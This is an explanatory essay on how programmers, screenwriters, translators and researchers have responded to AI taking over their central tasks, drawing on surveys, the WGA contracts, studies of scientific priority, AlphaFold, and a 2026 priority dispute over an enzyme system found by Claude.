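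In a survey of 1,923 people in Canada and the United States, those who challenged the AI's answers or added their own research felt more ownership of their ideas than those who accepted the answers, according to The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026). This is only a correlation, and confident people may be more likely to challenge an AI in the first place.

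An amateur baker can refuse a bread machine and keep baking, because nobody else needs the loaf to be cheap, but a professional baker's employer pays for the result and can insist on the machine. The consumer studies by Leung and colleagues are therefore little help in predicting whether workers will manage to keep their central tasks. But they do show that people resist automation even when they have no income to lose, so workers' objections are probably not only about money.

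Short experiments may also exaggerate the loss, because they end before people can adapt. Strich and colleagues describe research by Nelson and Irwin on librarians, whose skill at finding information became less necessary when search engines arrived. The librarians at first disparaged internet searches and stressed how different their own work was, but over time they began to use search engines and redefined their role around them.

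The loan consultants had less room to do this than the librarians, who could learn to search better than their visitors. Consultants couldn't overrule the lending system, however skilled they were. Some experienced consultants made a new role of advising customers on savings and other products, which they now had more time for. Some tried to recover their old role by changing the data, but the supplier introduced software to detect this.

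## How programmers, screenwriters and translators have responded

People don't always resist AI that takes the core of their role. AI can now do the central task of programmers, screenwriters and translators, but the three professions have responded differently. Most programmers adopted AI within a few years, screenwriters went on strike partly because of it, and many translators have accepted work correcting machine output, often for less money per word.

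Two rival explanations might account for these differences. One is how much control workers have over when to use AI and what to do with its output. The bank's loan consultants had almost none. The other is demand for the work. Workers who expect plenty of work next year can risk experimenting with AI, even on a task they love, while those already short of work have reason to see it as a competitor.

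### Programmers

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. The share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to the site's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). In a more recent Stack Overflow poll, 59% used AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps on their own, almost double the share in the 2025 survey.

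Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that the survey's respondents may not represent all developers, because they volunteer and mostly hear about the survey from Stack Overflow, which runs it. But the share using AI tools rose 35 percentage points in two years, which is too large a rise to come only from changes in who answered.

Programmers are a hard test of the popular claim because many of them like writing code. Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues surveyed 860 Microsoft developers in July 2025 for *AI Where It Matters* (2025). Developers rated how important and demanding each of their tasks was, how responsible they felt for the result, and how well the task fitted their interests and identity. They also rated how open they were to AI support for each task and how often they already used it.

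Of the developers who rated coding, 97% identified with it, the highest share for any of the 20 tasks. The table shows five of them. "High" and "low" are relative to the rest.

| Task | Developers who identify with it | Interest in AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 97.0% | High, and many already use it |
| System design | 91.3% | Low |
| Mentoring and onboarding | 70.0% | Low |
| Testing | 59.0% | High, and many already use it |
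| Documentation | 31.4% | High |

Developers welcome AI for documentation, which they dislike, and resist it for mentoring, which they care about, as the claim would suggest. Contrary to the claim, they also want AI's help with coding, the task they identify with most and the one employers hire them for. System design looks like a task they protect, but they also thought AI was bad at it. One developer complained that it favored old, familiar solutions over better modern ones.

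The researchers then estimated how each rating was related to openness and use, holding the other ratings constant. Developers who identified one standard deviation more strongly with a task were 0.09 standard deviations less open to AI support for it, as the popular claim predicts, but used AI for it 0.15 standard deviations more. Those who rated a task one standard deviation more important were 0.12 standard deviations more open to AI support and used it 0.16 standard deviations more. For a task rated one standard deviation higher on both identity and importance, openness would therefore be 0.03 standard deviations higher and use 0.31 higher. This may be why developers use AI so much for coding, which nearly all of them identify with and consider important.

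Oddly, developers use AI more for tasks they are less willing to share with it. Choudhuri and colleagues think they do so to extend their skills while protecting their ownership of the work. Developers who identify with coding may also do more of it, which gives them more occasions to use AI. Microsoft's developers may also feel pressure to use AI coding tools because the company sells them. The survey left out the few developers who had never used AI tools, some of whom may have been the strongest opponents of AI.

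### Relief and loss among engineers

One of the Microsoft developers wanted AI to produce configurations, tests and boilerplate (standard code that programs need repeatedly), "which I know how to write, but I don't want to write". Another hoped it would leave them the fun parts.

Some developers feared losing the parts of their work they enjoyed. One did not want AI to write code at all, because "That's the part I enjoy and is the core of my work". Another felt the same about building AI features into products, which they found satisfying and said took craftsmanship. Others worried more about their skills than their enjoyment. They expected that people who let AI do their thinking would miss chances to learn and end up with errors nobody understood.

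Many developers wanted AI to help with the code but wanted to make the decisions themselves. One would not fully delegate the final review of code to AI because "my approval puts my name on it". Developers also wanted to decide whether to release a product with known limitations, and to talk to clients and new colleagues themselves. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), which uses the same survey and so is not independent evidence, lists 22 AI systems that developers want and the limits they would put on them. It notes that AI support is still sparse in areas such as design, planning and compliance.

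Employers hire programmers to write code, and nearly all of the Microsoft developers identified with it, so it is hard to argue that coding was never central to the role. Defending the popular claim by saying that the core is solving problems and making decisions would mean choosing the core after seeing the reaction. Coding is better seen as a set of smaller tasks, some of which programmers were happy to hand over as long as they kept the rest. Similarly, the students who wrote stories with ChatGPT stayed proud of them when the idea was their own.

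The arrangement the Microsoft developers described may not last. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which reported on Anthropic's stock market filing. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reported that each Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

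An engineer who contributes 45 times as much code cannot read all of it as closely as code they wrote themselves, so AI probably has to do part of the checking too. Final review is one of the tasks the Microsoft developers most wanted to keep. The figures do not show how Anthropic's engineers feel about this. They may mind less than other programmers would, because they chose to work for an AI company.

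### Use without much happiness

Programmers use AI heavily, but many are not content at work. Of the 18,876 people who answered a question about how they felt at work in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 22% were happy, 33% were not happy, and 45% called themselves complacent. Stack Overflow found fewer happy and more unhappy respondents than before, and suggests that rapid innovation and uncertainty have made it harder to feel comfortable in a job. *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* (Cawley, 2026) also describes growing distrust of how AI may affect developers' jobs.

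Some of that distrust was visible a year earlier. Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools* reported that 64% of developers in 2025 did not see AI as a threat to their job, down from 68% in 2024. That majority fits the idea that programmers adopted AI readily because they expected demand for their work to continue. If their confidence keeps falling, their attitude to AI could worsen even if they enjoy coding just as much.

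The survey figures show that AI use and unhappiness among developers can rise together. But AI may not be the cause, and different people answer the survey each year.

Many developers also use AI without trusting it. Stack Overflow surveyed developers about learning with AI early in 2026. *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that lack of trust in the results was the most common barrier, named by 38% of daily AI users and 47% of weekly users. Only 1% used AI alone, and 58% combined it with technical documentation.

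Programmers can cope with an unreliable tool better than people in most professions because code is relatively easy to check. They can run a program and see whether it works, though some faults, such as security holes, are easy to miss. Screenwriters have no such test for a scene. Part of the gap in adoption may therefore come from how easily the work can be checked rather than how much people enjoy it.

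### What the screenwriters won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents US film and television writers, went on strike in 2023. According to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*, AI was at the center of the negotiations, and the studios at first refused to bargain over it. The two sides reached a deal after nearly five months. *Written By*, the WGA's magazine, describes AI as one factor in the strike and mentions studios giving more work to fewer writers. The strike is therefore strong evidence that writers were angry, but weaker evidence that AI was the main reason.

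The terms writers won are more informative, because they show which losses writers wanted protection from. Article 72 of the agreement, set out in WGA's *2023 MBA MOA* (2023), starts from the principle that AI is not a person and so cannot be a writer. AI-generated text is therefore not "literary material", the contract's term for the work that earns writers pay and credit.

Most of the article protects writers' credit and pay. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for an original screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite (invented figures). Without the agreement, the studio could generate a poor screenplay with AI, hire a writer to rewrite it, and save $60,000. The writer might do almost as much work as on an original but earn less and have to share the credit.

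Article 72 removes this saving. A studio that gives a writer an unpublished AI screenplay to rewrite has to disclose that AI wrote it and pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra amount due when a writer starts with no assigned material. The AI's text does not count as source material when the union decides credits, and it does not disqualify the writer from "separated rights", which include payments for sequels. If the studio then hires a second writer, it pays that person for a rewrite, and the first writer's version counts toward the credit as if no AI had been involved.

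Other terms protect the writer's choice. A studio cannot require writers to use a program such as ChatGPT to write scripts, though it can require software that checks for plagiarism or copyright infringement. A writer who wants to use AI needs the studio's consent and has to follow its policies. A script written this way still counts as the writer's own literary material.

These terms protect against some of the losses described in the previous section better than others. The ban on compulsory AI use protects the activity of writing and the credit rules protect recognition, but no contract can guarantee self-credit, the feeling that the work is one's own. A writer who rewrites an AI screenplay may lack that feeling even though they get the same official credit as for an original one.

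If writers had cared only about enjoying their work, they would have had little reason to specify what a studio owes them for rewriting an AI draft. Their emphasis on pay and credit does not prove that they care less about enjoyment, however, since enjoyment is hard to measure or enforce in a contract.

### From dislike to rules

Writers still disliked AI after the agreement. "Every writer I know loathes it," John Rogers, a member of the union's board, said in LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*. Arts and media workers in the Stanford survey also showed little desire for automation. Rogers nevertheless defended letting writers use AI with a studio's permission, because it might later prove useful for tasks such as research.

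The union also objects to AI that does a task most writers would presumably be happy to give up. WGA's *Know Your Rights* (2026) advises members to refuse if a studio asks to use AI to transcribe a pitch meeting, where a writer describes an idea in the hope of selling it. Taking notes is not the core of a screenwriter's role, but the transcript would give the studio a written version of the idea without paying for one. Concern about pay and ownership can explain this objection in a way that dislike of the task cannot.

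The next agreement, which runs from May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030, kept the earlier protections and added one about training AI on writers' work. A studio that is paid to let an outside company train a commercial AI system on scripts must notify the union in writing. The union can then ask for a meeting to discuss the license, including "remuneration, if any" (WGA, 2026), but the agreement does not guarantee writers a share of the money.

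The two sides signed the memorandum on April 4, four weeks before the old agreement ended, so there was no repeat of the 2023 strike. AI was a small part of the new deal. In its summary, the WGA calls the writers' health fund a key focus of the negotiations. A contraction in the industry had reduced the number of writing jobs, and more members were relying on credits from earlier years to keep their health coverage. The WGA does not attribute the contraction to AI in the summary.

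Protections for individual writers cannot stop that decline. Article 72 makes it pointless to use AI to pay a writer less for the same job, and the rule on how studios must credit writers helps those who have work, but a studio can still commission fewer scripts or hire fewer writers.

### Translators and post-editing

The central task of many translators has changed from translating to post-editing, which means correcting a machine's translation. Software divides a document into short segments and shows each one beside its machine translation, which the translator accepts, edits or replaces. Light post-editing only has to produce an accurate and understandable text, while full post-editing should produce one as good as a human translation.

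Clients often pay less per word for post-editing than for translation because they assume it is quicker. Translators lose money if they don't speed up enough to make up for the lower rate. For example, a translator who translates 2,500 words a day at 12 cents a word earns $300. If a client pays 60% of that rate, or 7.2 cents, for post-editing, the translator has to post-edit 4,167 words a day to earn the same amount.

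| Words per day | Daily pay | Days to finish 100,000 words | Total pay for 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500, translating | $300 | 40 | $12,000 |
| 3,500, correcting poor output | $252 | 29 | $7,200 |
| 5,000, correcting good output | $360 | 20 | $7,200 |

Under this arrangement, the translator bears the cost of bad machine output. A client who pays by the hour would bear it instead.

Even good AI output can hurt translators as a group. In the last row, a translator who has enough work earns $60 a day more than before, but the same document takes half as many days and brings in $4,800 less in total. Clients would have to order 67% more words for translators as a group to earn as much as before, and twice as many to keep them as busy. Cheaper translation may lead clients to order translations of documents they would once have left untranslated, but they may also decide that some documents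 no longer need a translator.

Many translators in the United Kingdom had already lost work to generative AI by early 2024. In a survey that January by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said generative AI had cost them work, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. Translators who had lost work may have been more likely to reply. But AI translation has improved since then, so the figures may now understate the losses.

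The effect on satisfaction probably depends on the text. A translator of washing machine manuals might be glad to let software produce repetitive safety warnings, but a translator of novels may most enjoy finding the right phrase, and a finished draft takes away the reason to look for one. Correcting can also be frustrating, because machine translations are often fluent even when they are wrong, and a translator paid by the word loses money by improving an acceptable sentence. Post-editing may also weaken translators' sense of ownership, as editing an AI draft did in the experiment with short articles.

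Freelance translators can refuse post-editing, but the client can then offer the job to someone else, which puts them in much the same position as the two postdocs in the earlier example. An agreement like the screenwriters' would change this because it would apply to every translator who might take the job. Such an agreement is harder to reach when workers are spread across many countries and sell their services to many clients.

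### Control, demand and dislike compared

The table compares the three professions. The scores are judgments, and those for translators are the least certain because their work and contracts vary so much.

| | Programmers | Screenwriters | Translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enjoyment of the central task** | High | High | High for literary work, lower for routine texts |
| **Control over using AI** | Medium: they often choose how to use it but face pressure to do so | Low before the 2023 agreement, high since | Low when clients offer only post-editing |
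| **Ownership of the output** | Medium: they answer for code that their employer owns | High: they receive credits and further payments | Usually low, higher for literary work |
| **Demand for the work** | Fairly strong in 2025, less certain since | Falling | Falling for many |
| **Response** | Rapid adoption, with growing unhappiness | A strike, then negotiated rules | Reluctant acceptance of post-editing, with complaints about pay |

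Programmers and screenwriters both greatly enjoy the central task of their work, so dislike of that task cannot explain why programmers resisted AI less strongly than screenwriters did.

Workers' control over AI explains their responses better than which tasks it takes. The clearest comparison is between screenwriters in 2023 and 2026. By Rogers's account, they loathed AI even after they won the first agreement, and AI became much better at writing in the following years. Their dislike had not obviously changed by 2026, but they settled without a strike. By then they had gained a veto over using AI and a guarantee of full pay for rewriting its drafts.

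This comparison covers only one profession at two points in time. Writers also had more urgent problems in 2026, such as their health fund, and people who are short of work may be less able to afford a strike. The agreement gave them both more control and better pay protection, so either could explain the difference.

Keen cooks in the studies by Leung and colleagues objected less to an automatic machine when they could control its settings. But promising workers a say did not improve their ratings of the imaginary technology Alpha. Having a say is weaker than having a veto, and workers may doubt that an employer will listen. Control might matter only when workers can enforce it, as the screenwriters can through their contract.

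Demand for their work explains some of the differences between the three groups that control over AI does not. Programmers had a less secure right to refuse AI than screenwriters have now, yet they adopted it when most of them did not see it as a threat to their jobs. Translators are in the worst position of the three, because many had little control and were losing work. But demand alone does not predict who will take collective action. Screenwriters had fewer jobs in 2026 than before and did not strike, while many translators who lost work had no union to organize a strike.

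Ownership is harder to separate from control, because the screenwriters' contract covers both. Ownership helps explain why writers object to AI transcripts of pitches, which would take no enjoyable work from them but would give studios something they had not paid for. It may also explain why programmers worry less about who wrote the code than about who approves it, since a programmer's name is usually attached to the decision to use the code, while a screenwriter's is on the script itself.

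Enjoyment and identity still matter within a profession. The developer who did not want AI to write code and the one who was tired of writing boilerplate worked for the same company, with similar tools and prospects, so control and demand probably don't explain their disagreement. Across all the Microsoft developers, however, identifying with a task reduced openness to AI only slightly. What people like about their work seems to influence which tasks they want to keep, but control and demand do more to explain why one profession adopted AI and another went on strike.

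## What happens to researchers when someone else solves their problem

Programmers, screenwriters and translators can keep working after AI learns to do their central task, as long as clients still want new programs, films and translations. Researchers depend on unsolved problems, and one correct solution can leave no more work to do on a problem. Once a team has worked out the shape of a protein, few funders will pay another team to find it again. Researchers lost problems to one another long before AI could solve any, so there is evidence of how losing a problem affects them.

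### How an open problem supports a researcher

To get a grant, a researcher names a question that nobody has answered, explains why the answer matters and proposes a way to make progress. The proposal rarely guarantees a full solution. A mathematician might offer to prove a special case of a conjecture (a statement mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved) and to develop a technique for the rest. Reviewers judge whether the problem is important and whether the researcher is likely to make progress on it. An open problem can therefore keep a researcher funded for years before anyone solves it.

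The first researcher to publish a solution gets the credit for it, which is called priority. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) quotes the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote in 1957 that property rights in science come down to "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in a result. Researchers in basic science can rarely sell what they discover, so credit takes the place of profit. Universities treat credit as evidence of ability when they hire and promote people, and funders do the same when they award grants. Holding a university post also helps a researcher win the next grant.

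Scientists also invest in this system before it rewards them. They train for years, and many accept a lower salary in return for the freedom to publish, as Stern's study of job offers showed. If someone else solves their problem, the scientists don't get that investment back.

### What an outside solution changes

Suppose a mathematician has a four-year grant to work on a conjecture, and someone else proves it at the end of the second year. The project loses only part of its value.

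| Part of the project | Value after someone else's proof |
|---|---|
| A full proof | Low, unless it is simpler or uses a new idea |
| A proof of a special case | Almost none, because the full proof covers it |
| A technique developed along the way | Unchanged, if it also works on other problems |
| Further results that assume the conjecture | Higher, because they no longer rest on an unproved statement |

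The mathematician has two years of funding left and needs a new plan, but the salary is safe for now because funders do not normally ask for their money back when someone else solves the problem first. US federal rules require researchers to get the agency's approval before they change a project's objectives, but agencies know that research often changes course.

A doctoral student is more exposed than an established professor, who has earlier papers to show an employer. A thesis has to make an original contribution, and students often base most of it on one problem. If someone else solves that problem in the student's first year, the student can choose another. In the fourth year, with a year of funding left, the student has to rescue what they can, perhaps by presenting their technique as the main result or by using the new proof to answer a further question.

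This risk also affects which problems students choose. A problem that other people have a 5% chance of solving each year has a 77% chance of still being open after five years. If the yearly chance rises to 30%, the chance of it still being open falls to 17%. Supervisors might then steer students toward short projects, even if longer ones would teach them more.

The full harm may only become clear when the grant ends and the researcher applies for another. The US National Science Foundation, for example, asks applicants what they achieved with its earlier grants. The mathematician has less to report than they had hoped, and can no longer seek funding to work on the conjecture. They may have to propose work on a new question and compete with people who have studied it for longer. But if the new proof raises more questions, someone who spent two years on the conjecture is well placed to pursue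 them.

### The measured cost of losing a race

One research team scoops another when it publishes a result first on a problem both are working on. The harm to the scooped team is hard to measure, because teams often abandon scooped projects and leave no record of them. Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether two teams were answering the same question.

Hill and Stein avoided both difficulties by studying structural biology, where each project has the clear goal of finding the three-dimensional shape of a particular molecule, usually a protein. Journals require scientists to upload the structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, before they publish. The archive keeps it hidden until around the time of publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein looked for cases in which two or more teams had uploaded the same structure before any of them could see a rival's.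 They counted the first team whose structure became public as the winner.

They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. Better teams might have won more often and received more citations regardless of who won. But low-ranked teams sometimes beat high-ranked ones, and the outcome was hard to predict. The economists also adjusted for differences between the teams.

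Being scooped had a moderate effect. Scooped papers were 2.6% less likely to be published and nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten top journals. The average impact factor of their journals, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, was 0.19 standard deviations lower. They also received 21% fewer citations than the winning papers. Most of this gap came from the difference in journals, and it fell to 4% when Hill and Stein accounted for where the papers appeared.

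The researchers also asked 822 structural biologists what they would expect in a race like this, and the biologists were much too pessimistic.

| | What scientists expected | What the archive showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing a scooped paper | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost | 59% | 21% |

These races help separate the loss of recognition from the other two losses described earlier, the activity and self-credit. The losing teams had already done the work and knew they had solved the structure without help from the winner, so they mainly lost recognition. Scientists' exaggerated fears suggest that they care a great deal about recognition, although they may simply have misjudged how journals treat the second paper.

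Some of the losers' careers suffered too. Five years later, they were about 6% less likely than the winners to be uploading structures and 2% less likely to be publishing in the life and medical sciences. Their later work received 20% fewer citations (34% fewer for newcomers and 16% fewer for veterans), which fits the idea that a doctoral student has more to lose than a professor.

Hill and Stein also studied teams that were scooped earlier, when a rival published after they had collected their data but before they had uploaded a structure. These teams had time to adapt. They often used the winner's structure to help work out their own, added further structures, and wrote more about what the protein does. This offset some of the penalty, but they took 1.4 years longer to get from data to upload than teams scooped later.

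Fear of losing can make research worse. In a companion paper, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein argue that the most promising projects attract the most rivals, so scientists rush them. Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine from Northwestern University's business school, reports that scientists in the most competitive races uploaded their protein structures two months sooner than those working on less sought-after proteins, but their work was of significantly lower quality. Rushing may help scientists beat a rival laboratory working at a similar pace, but it is little help against an AI that might finish overnight.

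Mathematicians could lose less than structural biologists, because two proofs of a theorem can teach different things, whereas a protein has one right structure and a second paper about it may add little. They could also lose more, because a second experiment confirms the first, while a theorem with a correct proof does not need confirming. Hill and Stein's main results also concern people who had finished their work, so they are weaker evidence about someone who is halfway through and has nothing to publish.

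### Competition across a whole field

A scientist whose problem is solved by someone else can move to another one. Recovering is harder if the new rivals are strong across the whole field, as American mathematicians found after the Soviet Union collapsed. Over 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to NBER's summary of the research (2012).

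In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran used records of publications, citations and employers to study how the arrival of Soviet mathematicians affected those already working in the United States. Mathematicians whose research overlapped with the Soviets' became less productive and were less likely to write "home run" papers. They were also more likely to move to a lower-quality institution or to stop publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for the lost output, so the total output of American mathematics did not fall, even though many individual careers suffered.

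The Soviet newcomers competed for university posts and journal space as well as for problems. Some Americans may have moved to a worse institution because a Soviet mathematician got the job they wanted, rather than because anyone had solved their problem. AI does not fill university posts, so it may push fewer people out of jobs this way, unless universities decide they need fewer mathematicians. But it can compete for problems and journal space on a much larger scale than a few hundred people can.

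Changing fields also offers less protection against AI than it did against Soviet competition. An American mathematician in a field where the Soviets were strong could try to move to one where they were weak. If AI is good at both fields, moving might gain the mathematician only a little time.

### How one mathematician emptied a field

Even a single person can drive others away from a subject by solving its problems too quickly. In the 1970s, the American mathematician William Thurston did this in the study of foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a closed book.

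*A glimpse into Thurston's work* (2020) describes how quickly Thurston produced results on foliations. In 1972, he published a short note showing that a number used to distinguish some foliations can take every possible value, which solved two open problems. Two years later, he published three papers with a series of breakthroughs. He also found the exact conditions under which a space has a foliation.

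Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, recalled that mathematicians began to leave the field of foliations within a couple of years after his early results. They advised each other not to enter it because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped choosing the subject. Some people told him, as a compliment, that he was "killing the field".

Thurston thought the field still had good questions. He blamed the way he had written his papers, which assumed so much background that newcomers struggled to learn from them. He also thought he had misunderstood what other mathematicians wanted. He had assumed they wanted answers they could use to solve further problems, but they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves, and their careers depended on what he called "theorem-credits".

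When Thurston later studied three-dimensional spaces, he tried to avoid the same outcome. He sent notes on his ways of thinking to about 1,200 people, explained the background in lectures, and was slow to publish proofs of all the theorems he could prove. This left room for others to get credit for new proofs, and by his account the field thrived.

The two episodes are not a controlled comparison, since the subjects were different and Thurston was better known by the second. He was also judging his own influence. But later work supports his view that there was still much to discover about foliations. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) notes that the 1976 paper that supposedly finished off the field had called for more research, using methods that made foliations easier to picture. Decades later, the mathematician Gaël Meigniez returned to Thurston's ideas and found unexpected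 new results.

Thurston's story fits the claim that people resist losing the core of their role, although mathematicians in his field responded by leaving rather than protesting. They expected him to prove the best theorems before they could, even though many remained unproved. He soon moved on to other interests, since one person can work on only so many problems. Researchers who expect AI to keep solving their field's problems have less reason to hope it will move on.

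### Protein structures after AlphaFold

An outside solution can take away one group's central task and remove an obstacle for another. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, did both. Some researchers had spent their careers on predicting these shapes, while many more biologists needed them for other purposes, such as finding a drug that binds to a protein.

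Specialists in predicting protein shapes had measured their progress since 1994 in a contest called CASP, held every two years. The organizers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet made public. In 2020, the second version of AlphaFold, a program from the company DeepMind, won by a wide margin. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as experiments, so the company had largely solved the specialists' best-known problem.

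After AlphaFold, many researchers in protein structure prediction moved to related problems. David Baker's group at the University of Washington released its own predictor, RoseTTAFold, in 2021, then used AI to expand its earlier work on designing proteins that do not exist in nature. Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the other half for prediction. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University helped build OpenFold, an open version of AlphaFold that other scientists can retrain. CASP, the field's prediction competition, dropped some of its old categories in 2022 and added harder ones, such as the shapes of RNA molecules and of proteins bound to small molecules.

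These examples probably make the change look easier than it was, because successful groups are the easiest to follow. A lesser-known specialist who lost a grant or left science would not appear among them. The examples do show that a field can continue after its central problem is solved if its members' skills are still useful for related problems.

Biologists who needed structures for other work had a simpler reason to be pleased, which was that they could use the predictions in their research. The Innovative Genomics Institute describes how the biochemist Jennifer Doudna's laboratory used AlphaFold to look for enzymes in the Cas13 family, which are part of some bacteria's defenses against viruses. Scientists usually search for such enzymes by comparing sequences, but related proteins can have similar shapes even when their sequences have diverged. The team combined predicted shapes with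 older software and found previously unknown Cas13 enzymes.

By late 2025, Google DeepMind counted more than three million users of AlphaFold's database in over 190 countries. Most had probably never predicted protein structures for a living, so they could use the predictions without losing the core of their role. Philip Romero, a protein engineer who thought satisfaction in his field was "way up", is one of them. A survey of all biologists would mostly record the opinions of people like him and include few from people who had predicted structures for a living, just as a hospital's survey of its doctors would miss the transcriptionists.

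The experimenters Hill and Stein studied fell between the two groups. AlphaFold could predict many of the protein structures they used to spend months working out. But they still had to check uncertain predictions and study proteins that change shape or work in large assemblies. The predictions could also help them interpret their data. The Protein Data Bank passed 200,000 structures in January 2023 and has kept growing, so AlphaFold did not end experiments.

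### The dispute over a CRISPR-like system

AlphaFold solved a well-known open problem. In 2026, Anthropic reported an AI discovery that another team believed it had already made but had not published. The company announced on September 23, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), that Claude had found an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 copies of Claude searched DNA data for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 enzymes of one type, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on the best 20.

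Biologists already knew the enzyme at the center of the discovery. Anthropic said the new parts were a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside it. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that scientists have turned into a tool for editing genes. Laboratory tests showed the repeats are active when the virus infects a bacterium, but as of October nobody knew what they do.

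Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which draws on a New York Times report, says the team had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons" and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its findings but had shared some with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later versions of Claude on this information.

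Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team could not read them. Mestre later said that he was not accusing the company of deliberately taking his work and could not show that it had. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search and supplied more existing knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He still called the result "essentially the same finding".

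In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues at Anthropic write that records of the search show Claude noticed the unusual repeats by reading the DNA directly. Bot Mutiny adds that the search ran without human intervention, while people directed the later analysis. This supports Anthropic's account of who spotted the pattern, though it does not show what Claude had learned in training.

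The similarity between the two findings does not prove that information leaked, because scientists often make the same discovery independently. Hill and Stein found more than a thousand such cases in one field. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems." But outsiders cannot compare the findings in detail until the Copenhagen team publishes its work.

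Priority usually goes to whoever publishes first, so Anthropic has the stronger claim even if Mestre's team saw the repeats earlier. Fame may add to this advantage. In the races Hill and Stein studied, a well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one got 65% of the two papers' citations, while a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%.

The Copenhagen team could still make the more important discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a biologist's widely shared argument that spotting a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is finding out what it does. Structural biologists who lost a race early responded similarly, by writing more about how their protein works. But Anthropic is also studying the new system's function, so Mestre's team could lose a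 second race.

Mestre has since stopped using Claude. If other scientists also stop sharing unpublished work with AI tools, they will lose help with code and writing. They would then be resisting AI that does tasks they may dislike, because they fear losing credit for being first in their core work.

### Who gains from an answer

A funder could reply that none of this is its concern. Suppose a medical charity budgets $10 million to search for a treatment, and an outside company finds one after the charity has spent half the money. Patients benefit immediately, and the charity can spend the other $5 million on another disease. It would be wrong to make patients wait so that the charity's own researchers could find the treatment. Those researchers lose credit, but the charity funded them in order to help patients, and the treatment does that no matter who finds it.

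This argument is strongest when the answer is useful even if nobody understands it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation. If AI discovered an equally safe and effective drug for a serious disease, few patients would refuse it just because nobody knew how it worked.

Some problems are also valuable because solving them produces new methods. Few people needed to know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but the methods Andrew Wiles developed to prove it have helped mathematicians prove many other results. A machine that only confirmed the theorem would have been much less useful to mathematicians. An AI that supplies a full proof is more useful, but someone still has to find the ideas in it that apply to other problems.

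Most research is valuable both for its results and for what researchers learn by doing it. Thurston pointed out that mathematicians sometimes want a theorem only so they can rely on it in their own work, without learning the proof. But a cure is of limited use without people who can test it, choose the right dose and notice when it stops working. They often learn these skills by doing research whose outcome nobody knows.

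The main reply to the funder is that a field's ability to use answers depends on the people it trains, and people may not enter it if they expect someone else to solve all the good problems. Thurston wrote in 1994 that few mathematicians still understood foliations as well as experts had at the subject's height, though a funder that looked only at his theorems would have counted the 1970s as a great success. He believed that neighboring fields would have progressed faster if people had stayed in the subject.

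The reply gives funders a reason to pay directly for training and explanation, which they used to get as a by-product of paying for solutions. It does not justify turning down an answer or reserving problems for people. AI may make training and explanation cheaper. An AI that finds a proof might be able to answer every student's questions about it, whereas Thurston could not sit down with each of his 1,200 readers.

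Students would still need a way to build a career. Hill and Stein note that some journals now offer a grace period for scooped papers. This helps a team that has almost finished, but not a student in the middle of a thesis. That student needs hiring committees to give credit for explaining and extending someone else's result. Pure mathematicians need this credit more than medical researchers do, because so much of the value of their work lies in understanding and because AI began to solve their problems in large numbers in 2026.

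## Mathematicians and the AI proofs of 2026

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, the problem of how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős had posed it 80 years earlier and offered $500 for an answer. Some leading mathematicians were delighted. The Washington Post quoted Noga Alon of Princeton, who called the result a "spectacular solution", and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who wrote that AI was helping people to "more fully explore the cathedral of mathematics".

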